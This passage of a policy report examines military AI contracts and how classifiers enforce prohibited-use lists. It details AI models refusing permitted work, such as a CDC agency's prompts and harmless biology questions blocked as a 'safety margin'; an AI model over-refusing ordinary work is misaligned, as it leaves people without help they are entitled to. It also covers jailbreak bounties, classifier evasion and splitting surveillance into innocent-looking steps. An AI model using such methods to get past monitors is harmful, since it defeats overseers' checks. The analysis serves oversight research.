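| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might carry out the sabotage | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures under review | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |
| Main reason for the designation, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal to accept the contract terms |

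The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference, because an American software company fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary". But both laws are about sabotage and manipulation, and refusing a contract term doesn't by itself show that a company might tamper with its product. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more freedom to infer that risk from a refusal.

The courts also disagreed about the facts. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas begins with Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) summarizes the ruling as finding that the designation stemmed from this refusal and not from the company's speech. The distinction matters to other AI companies because a vendor that insists on limits risks only the loss of business under Lin's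 reading, while under the D.C. Circuit's, insisting can lead to an official finding that the vendor's product is a security risk.

Even so, the Washington ruling doesn't revive everything Lin struck down. It supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It doesn't let Hegseth forbid contractors from using Claude in their other business, nor does it cover Trump's order to civilian agencies.

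### Rehearing and the role of Congress

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

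The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split panel and the conflict with the California decision make this case a stronger candidate for rehearing than most.

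The government had appealed Lin's temporary order of March 26 to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against her August decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit, so two appeals courts could disagree about the same events, and the Supreme Court might have to resolve the conflict.

Congress could settle the main question sooner by amending both statutes. It could provide that refusing a contract term or criticizing the government isn't by itself evidence of a supply chain risk. It could also require notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon designates an American company, except in a real emergency. The Pentagon could still reject vendors that insist on limits. Such a law also wouldn't protect Americans from lawful mass surveillance, because the Pentagon could buy a model from a company that had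 agreed to any lawful use. To provide that protection, Congress would have to restrict the surveillance itself.

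## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the contracts that followed

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic on February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified military work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" for that work: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. The first two resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. But OpenAI accepted the term Anthropic had rejected, which lets the Pentagon use the AI for "all lawful purposes".

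A company can hold both positions if its red lines mostly repeat existing law. OpenAI's published clauses mostly do, except possibly on personal data that the government buys.

### The clauses of February 28

The clause permitting all lawful purposes also requires any use to fit "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It doesn't specify whose protocols these are, and if they are the Pentagon's, the Pentagon can rewrite them.

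The weapons clause bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon select its own targets once senior officials have approved the weapon. Pentagon policy arguably doesn't require human control over each attack by such a weapon, so the clause wouldn't apply. Vendors don't normally have grounds to complain if the Pentagon breaks its own rules, but the clause does give OpenAI those grounds.

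The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". If the Pentagon used the model to decide which employees lose their security clearances, it would cross OpenAI's red line, but it would break the contract only if an existing rule required a person to approve those decisions.

For intelligence work, the February text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance statutes, an executive order and its own directives. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Almost any limit on a program, such as a list of search terms, could make the monitoring "constrained". Another clause allowed domestic law enforcement only as permitted by applicable law, including the Posse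 Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the military out of policing. Neither clause clearly forbade anything that was already legal.

OpenAI says a change in the law wouldn't weaken these limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this best for weapons testing, where it cites the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The ban on directing autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy", without a date. The surveillance statutes have years in their names, but Congress has amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 many times, and a reference to it doesn't normally mean the original text.

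Another part of the contract may freeze the rules as they stood in February 2026. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the public can't judge how such a freeze would work without the full agreement. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to revise the weapons directive. If the contract has no freeze, a looser directive would automatically loosen the weapons clause.

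### What changed on March 2

The first version provoked a public backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to Tillipman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On March 2, OpenAI announced two more sentences on surveillance.

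| | Original text | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Domestic surveillance", including tracking and monitoring |
| Data | "Private information" | Also "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Whom it protects | U.S. persons | U.S. persons and nationals |
| Qualifiers | "Unconstrained", "as consistent with these authorities" | "Intentionally", "deliberate", "consistent with applicable laws" |
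| Autonomous weapons | Banned where existing rules require human control | No change |

The reference to bought data is the most important addition. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had told a questioner online that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercially available data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) shows she was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved it. A contract that only required the Pentagon to follow the law would probably have allowed these purchases.

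Under an ordinary reading, the new text forbids the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to track Americans through purchased data, even if the purchase is legal. It also isn't limited to "mass" surveillance, so it could protect a single person. In these respects it is broader than OpenAI's own red line.

The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", allow a narrower reading. Tillipman thinks they let the Pentagon interpret the limit, since it interprets and applies the laws in question. On that view, surveillance that the Pentagon considers lawful wouldn't breach the clause. But the sentence on bought data would then have little effect, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. OpenAI would have a reasonable argument against this reading in court, although it could have avoided the problem by writing "even if otherwise lawful".

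The word "intentionally" creates a second gap. If analysts bought phone location records to find a foreign spy's contacts, the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking the spy and collected Americans' movements only incidentally. Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental results or adopting procedures that apply whenever a model produces such results.

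OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies "like the NSA" won't use its services without a new agreement. This exclusion would be stricter than the law, but OpenAI hasn't published a clause that contains it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the provision was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as work on the war with Iran. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) Even if the exclusion is binding, it may not cover intelligence staff in other parts of the military. The journalist Jack Poulson has reported an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, which works closely with the NSA but is a military command.

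### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Tech Policy Press argues that the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful purpose" implies that it considers some domestic mass surveillance legal, so a promise to obey the law can't rule that surveillance out. Carson doubted that the Pentagon would use the word "surveillance" if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said OpenAI and the Pentagon may have understood their contract differently.

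OpenAI replies that the Pentagon told it mass domestic surveillance was illegal and said it had no plans to use the models for that purpose. Both may be sincere, but this assurance doesn't rule out the analysis of bought records if the Pentagon doesn't count that as surveillance. OpenAI's stronger argument is that the contract's wording is only one layer of protection. It claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, because OpenAI controls how the models run.

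The criticism of the contract language is largely right about weapons and high-stakes decisions, where the clauses follow existing rules. It is less convincing about the amended surveillance clause, which arguably bans a practice the law allows. How much the other layers of protection add depends on what OpenAI can see on a classified network and whether it can act on what it sees.

### What the safeguards could detect

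OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and doesn't install them on "edge devices" such as drones. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need to run the model on board. That argument is good when applied to a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data center could select a target and send the coordinates to a drone over a working link. Cloud-only access wouldn't reveal such a use by itself. Its main advantage is that prompts have to pass through servers where OpenAI's safety software can examine them.

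That software includes classifiers, which OpenAI says it can run and update to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier might catch a request for the daily movements of a list of named Americans. If the list contains only phone numbers, the classifier may not be able to tell whether their owners are American, where the data came from or why the analyst wants it. The weapons clause is even harder to check, because a breach depends on whether Pentagon policy requires human control over a particular weapon, and a prompt is unlikely to mention that.

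Someone also has to read the alerts. OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but hasn't explained whether they will see every alert from classified systems, how quickly they will see them, or whether they can stop a task already running. If they can see every alert promptly and stop running tasks, OpenAI is in a much stronger position than Anthropic was with Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic couldn't read.

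OpenAI's engineers could learn things about military use of its models that no classifier can detect. A contract document dated February 27 allows the company to place them in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An engineer who helps connect the model to a targeting program knows what the program is for. But the engineers would see only part of the Pentagon's work, because it has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, and a security clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see every project. Their main job is also to make the system work for the people they would have to report. Even if they noticed a breach, secrecy rules could prevent them from describing it to managers without clearances.

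OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it. That right wouldn't help OpenAI detect a violation, and by the time OpenAI used it, the surveillance or strike would already have happened. Poulson identifies OpenAI's original award as an "Other Transaction" agreement, which falls outside the usual federal procurement rules. Those rules typically require a contractor to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. An Other Transaction has only the dispute procedures that the two sides negotiated, so OpenAI's right to leave could be stronger or weaker than normal.

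### Blocking a lawful request

OpenAI's contract permits the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the software refused a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, and the published clauses don't settle this. In his January memorandum, Secretary Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording could cover refusals as well as contract terms.

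Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He didn't describe the software as binding on the government, and he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract, released in September, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

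The evidence is mixed. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those released was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that they agreed to an expanded version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's account is still plausible, though even by that account the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses.

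### Later changes to OpenAI's agreement

On March 3, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the revised deal. OpenAI has since told The Intercept that its restrictions are in the "signed agreement", which it said bans the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The weapons clause published in February included an exception that this description lacks. Either the final contract is stricter than the published clause or OpenAI's summary leaves out the exception.

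The released contract could help answer this, but the Pentagon blacked out its entire section on "System Oversight". The military's use of OpenAI has meanwhile expanded. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on August 31 the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work. It isn't publicly known whether the clauses written for classified networks also apply to that product.

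### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon on classified work in late April. The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. It reportedly states that the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the oversight condition applies to both uses, the contract could allow domestic mass surveillance with human oversight.

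Google also gave up more technical control than OpenAI says it did. Tom's Hardware reports that Google agreed to help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes the contract as giving Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google says that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security.

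Much less is known about the others. xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as DefenseScoop reported. The eight were SpaceX (which includes xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Google, Oracle and Reflection, a smaller developer. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

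The contract papers obtained by The Intercept contain no "System Oversight" section for Google or xAI. The two companies may still have such terms in their contracts for classified networks, which the Pentagon had not yet released.

The same approach could spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", according to Tillipman. Companies can still decline a project before signing a contract. Google, for example, withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

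### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

The White House memorandum of June 2026 turned the Pentagon's bargaining position into policy for all national security agencies. Under Section 2(c), they must ensure that no company has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows "materially modify" and probably applies to the whole list. On a stricter reading, it covers only modifications, so a company could never have the capability to disable a system, even with permission.

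Section 2(c) concerns what a company could do, so it is a problem even for a vendor that has never cut off access to its model. A company that hosts a model in the cloud can normally cut off access, and one that updates its classifiers can make the model refuse tasks it performed the day before. OpenAI presents the control these safeguards give it as its main advantage over Anthropic's earlier arrangement, but section 2(c) treats that control as a risk to the mission.

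The section makes sense as protection against sabotage or a vendor that withdraws during a battle. But it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that helps an office write newsletters, since no mission depends on one. It also instructs agencies rather than companies, so it affects a vendor only when an agency changes a contract or the way a system runs.

Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They can do this "for default", which means the company is at fault and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling its model through a larger defense company.

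The law firm Crowell & Moring reads section 3(b) as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably its purpose, given the dispute with Anthropic, but the text doesn't mention usage limits. Asking for a limit once, during negotiations, is hardly a repeated pattern. As written, the section also applies to a company that repeatedly helps an agency conduct unlawful surveillance, because section 2(d) prohibits that. *Harden It or Ship It?*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, warns that the provision turns broad policy language into a serious contract remedy. A vendor can't easily tell which conduct would trigger it.

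Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year when they need a company for national security, such as for urgent operations or testing. The agency head must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't specify whether an agency can renew an exception. Breaking Defense notes that an exception would allow the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A company may therefore keep its limits for a while if agencies need its model and no competitor offers a close substitute.

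### The limits that remain possible

The memorandum restricts a vendor's power over a working system more than it restricts what the two sides may promise each other. The any-lawful-use clause required by Hegseth's memorandum is a separate obstacle to such promises. The two documents together leave roughly these options:

| Limit or safeguard | Is it still possible? |
|---|---|
| A clause that repeats existing law | Yes, and it gives the vendor a contractual complaint if an agency breaks that law |
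| A clause that bans a lawful use | NSPM-11 doesn't forbid it outright, but it conflicts with the any-lawful-use clause unless the Pentagon agrees to an exception |
| Vendor approval for particular operations | No, if refusing approval would prevent the use of a system the mission depends on |
| Refusals trained into the model before delivery | Yes, if the government knows about them and accepts them |
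| A classifier that blocks requests | Probably only if the government approves its rules and later updates |
| A classifier that records or flags requests | Yes, because it doesn't interrupt the system, though secrecy may keep the vendor from seeing the results |
| A remote off switch | Not for a system the mission depends on, unless the government controls or approves its use |
| Termination by the vendor | Perhaps, if the agency can keep the system running until it has a replacement |
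| Refusing to supply the next model | Yes, unless the government uses its emergency powers to compel supply |

An agency that wanted to keep a limit on surveillance could combine several of these measures. The contract could ban the use of purchased data on Americans, a classifier could record suspicious requests, and the agency's inspector general could read the records and report breaches to Congress. This arrangement would detect misuse that a contract clause alone would miss, and it would fit section 2(c) because the vendor would have no power to interrupt a mission. The Pentagon would have to agree to it.

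## Whether classifiers can enforce a prohibited-use list

A government contract can let a classifier record suspicious requests without interrupting anyone's work, but the records are useful only if the classifier can recognize a forbidden request. The best published evidence concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has built a classifier for that field that withstood most attacks in testing and blocked about one ordinary prompt in 2,000. Classifiers are much less suited to enforcing bans on surveillance or automated decisions, because the text of a prompt often doesn't show what makes the use forbidden.

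### How a written rule becomes a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic's researchers turned a ban on helping with chemical weapons into working software. The process has five steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", which here means a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side.
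2. A language model without safety training writes example prompts and answers for both sides. Software then translates and rewords them and adds known tricks for getting past safeguards.
3. The developers train another language model on these examples until it can score new text for how likely it is to be harmful.
4. They choose a threshold, and the system treats anything that scores above it as forbidden.
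5. They choose an action. The system can log the request, send it to a human reviewer, pass it to a less capable model or block it.

The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content, because without it a classifier can easily learn to treat any mention of toxic chemicals as suspicious. Usage policies rarely include a list of permitted content, so the people who write the classifier's constitution have to decide what the policy means.

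The threshold is also a policy decision, although customers never see it. A lower threshold catches more forbidden requests and blocks more permitted ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals below fixed limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations.

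Even an accurate classifier fails if the system doesn't stop the answers it flags. Anthropic's output classifier checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. During one test, a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### What the weapons classifiers achieved

Anthropic's first prototype was very hard to defeat, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

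The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained a classifier that needed less computing power. In automated tests, the new system blocked more than 95% of attacks, including kinds that were not in its training data. Claude's safety training alone blocked only 14%. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased the computing power required by 23.7%.

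These two sets of results come from different systems. People attacked the prototype, while the improved version faced only automated attacks. The study therefore didn't show that a single system could withstand thousands of hours of human attacks without interfering with ordinary use.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found that attackers could get past the older design by disguising a request or its answer, because separate classifiers read the two. Their new classifier reads them together. To save money, they also put a "probe" in front of it, which is a simple calculation on the internal activity the main model already produces as it writes. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

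The paper compares four versions:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with question and answer read separately | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Read together, in two stages | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

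The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. A company can afford to apply a safeguard to every request if the safeguard adds almost nothing to the price of running the model.

The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when they rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains little of the difference. Attackers also found few weaknesses in either version, one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the version without a probe. At the rate for the version without a probe, 198,000 attempts would be expected to yield between one and two weaknesses, so finding only one could be luck.

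Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty program did find some for the two-stage version without a probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. One evasion method lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. However, the researchers expect attackers to develop methods that weaken the model less.

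### Why most flagged prompts are harmless

A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time can still be wrong about almost everything it flags when forbidden prompts are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million prompts a day, 100 of them forbidden, and the classifier catches 99% of the forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it would flag 99 forbidden prompts and about 10,000 permitted ones.

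Suppose a classifier screens 10 million prompts, 100 of which are forbidden. If it catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted prompts, or about 10,000, it flags roughly 10,100 prompts in all. Only about 1% of the flagged prompts are forbidden.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of prompts that are forbidden, c is the share of forbidden prompts that the classifier catches, and f is the share of permitted prompts that it wrongly flags. In the example, p is one in 100,000, so f would also have to be about one in 100,000 for half of the flags to be correct. That is a hundredth of the 0.1% assumed above.

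A second classifier can help by checking only what the first one flags. Suppose it confirms 95% of the forbidden prompts it receives and clears 99% of the permitted ones:

| | Forbidden prompts | Permitted prompts | Share that is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| After the second classifier | 94 | about 100 | 48% |

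Almost half of the remaining flags are now correct, but the system misses six forbidden prompts instead of one.

This calculation is optimistic because the second classifier receives the permitted prompts that are hardest to recognize as harmless. Both classifiers may well flag a question about how a pesticide affects the nerves, for example. If the second one cleared only 90% of the permitted prompts it received, 1,000 would remain flagged, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. It therefore helps if the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a language-model classifier gave less similar scores than two language-model classifiers did.

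The first stage can also be used to save money. It can then flag prompts freely, because a flag only leads to a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces this idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first check that needed little computation discarded most of the candidates.

If Anthropic's 2026 system received the 10 million prompts in the example, it would send about 550,000 to the second stage and refuse about 5,000. Even if it caught all 100 forbidden prompts, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

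Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Logging 10,000 harmless prompts takes few resources. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, the first classifier alone creates about 500 hours of work a day, and adding the second reduces this to about ten. Suspending an account after a single flag would punish thousands of innocent people every day.

How many wrongful refusals are acceptable also depends on the ban. Refusing 5,000 harmless prompts a day may be reasonable if it stops a few people who want to make a nerve agent, but it would be hard to justify for a ban on compiling a timeline of someone's public posts.

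### When attacker and defender ask for the same thing

A classifier can mistake a harmless request for a harmful one because its rules are too crude. Better rules can fix that, but they can't distinguish a legitimate researcher from an attacker who sends the same text.

Anthropic faced both problems with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions at launch and sent them to a less capable model. It considered Fable 5 good enough at biology to give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

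In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". The false positives affected independent tests of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

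In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts to comment on it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Most of the benefit went to people with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Fable 5 still didn't answer professional questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

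Overly broad rules had evidently caused most of the blocking. The professional questions are harder because legitimate and prohibited work can involve the same science. For instance, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and a classifier can't determine why someone wants to grow it just by using a more detailed constitution.

Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers:

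| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's systems to test its defenses | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in one's own software | Allow |

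Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, but bans them because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. For high-risk dual use, it says the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Users can state both in a prompt, but attackers can make the same claims.

### The CDC refusals and vetted access

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) probably ran into this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't describe those prompts, but an agency that fights epidemics has to ask about dangerous pathogens.

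The government's lawyers later referred to the incident repeatedly in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The court found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. Still, the government had some reason to bring it up, because a public health agency shouldn't have to discover in the middle of its work that its software won't answer.

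Anthropic fixed the problem by adapting the CDC's access. AI companies have since set up similar standing programs that check who a customer is and then relax the classifiers for that customer.

OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity program in April 2026, after some partners complained that earlier models had refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI recommends an ordinary verified tier for most defenders, who analyze malware or check software for flaws. It has a more permissive model for those authorized to attack a system as a test.

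Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, has three tiers:

- Individuals can apply only for the lowest, called Defense Access.
- Organizations can also apply for Red Team Access, for staff who test defenses by attacking them.
- Specialized Access requires an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government.

Applicants describe their security work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Approved customers must still follow the usage policy, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access at any time.

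Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites other organizations to apply with details of their proposed work. Anthropic has begun enrolling life scientists in a program it is setting up with the US government.

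Vetting gives the company information that no prompt contains, but a verified employee can still misuse a tool, and someone can steal the employee's password. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

The person making a request may also not be the person the AI company vetted. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who concealed both their location and the purpose of their work. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Each request could look legitimate, but the overall pattern led Anthropic to cut off access. A vetted company could also pass on requests from people Anthropic has not vetted, so Anthropic requires separate approval before a customer in its cybersecurity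 program uses the model on behalf of its own clients.

OpenAI may likewise restrict its more permissive cyber models when it doesn't store customers' data or when requests arrive through another company's platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In those cases, OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose of the request.

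Vetting also favors applicants who can easily prove what they do, such as a large hospital or a national health agency. An independent researcher, or a small laboratory in a country that the company considers risky, may have an equally good reason to ask but no way to prove it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. So company staff end up deciding which professions and countries get a model's full abilities, and their decisions don't appear in the public usage policy.

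Another way to help defenders is to give them only the finished product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users receive a software patch or a security alert but can't direct the model themselves. This suits routine work, such as repairing a known program, but is less useful to a scientist who doesn't yet know which question to ask.

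### What the text of a prompt can show

Classifiers work best when the forbidden thing is the text itself, as with instructions for making a weapon. Many entries on prohibited-use lists also depend on a purpose, on the number of people affected or on what someone does afterwards:

| Prohibited use | What a prompt or answer can show | What it often can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Making a chemical weapon | Instructions for a dangerous step | Whether the user works on defenses against such weapons |
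| Making intimate images of a real person | The image | Whether the person consented |
| Inferring employees' emotions | A request to rate moods from voice recordings | Whether the speakers are employees |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | Code that downloads photographs | Whether anyone runs the code, and on which websites |
| Mass surveillance | A search of some location records | How many people the whole project covers, and why |
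| Rejecting applicants without human review | A recommendation to reject someone | Whether a person reviews it before the letter goes out |

A company can get some of the missing information by auditing its customers. For example, it could require an employer to name the people who review rejections, and then inspect the records. A classifier can at most suggest which customers to audit first.

Surveillance is especially difficult for classifiers to detect because a user can divide it into ordinary steps. An analyst tracking protesters might ask for code that sorts phone locations by time and, in a later conversation, for help matching two tables of addresses. A delivery company could ask for both, so neither request justifies a flag when a classifier checks each conversation separately.

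A monitor could instead look at everything a customer does. Suppose one account in 100,000 is running a surveillance project, and such an account is twice as likely as any other to make each of these requests. After six requests, the odds that the account is running a surveillance project are still about 1 to 1,600. Surveillance becomes the more likely explanation only after 17 requests.

Adding up evidence across requests assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is rarely true. A delivery company that sorts phone locations will probably also match addresses, so the second request is weaker evidence than the first. A monitor would do better with one strong clue, such as a file of names labeled "protesters", than with dozens of weak ones.

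Monitoring of this kind also reduces customers' privacy. The company has to keep all customers' prompts and link them over weeks or months to find the few who are surveilling others. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires customers to let the company keep their data so that it can detect misuse. A law firm or hospital might reasonably refuse to allow this.

### How well models and people apply written rules

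The simplest way to enforce a policy is to give it to a general-purpose model and ask whether each prompt breaks it. The developer can then change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining the model.

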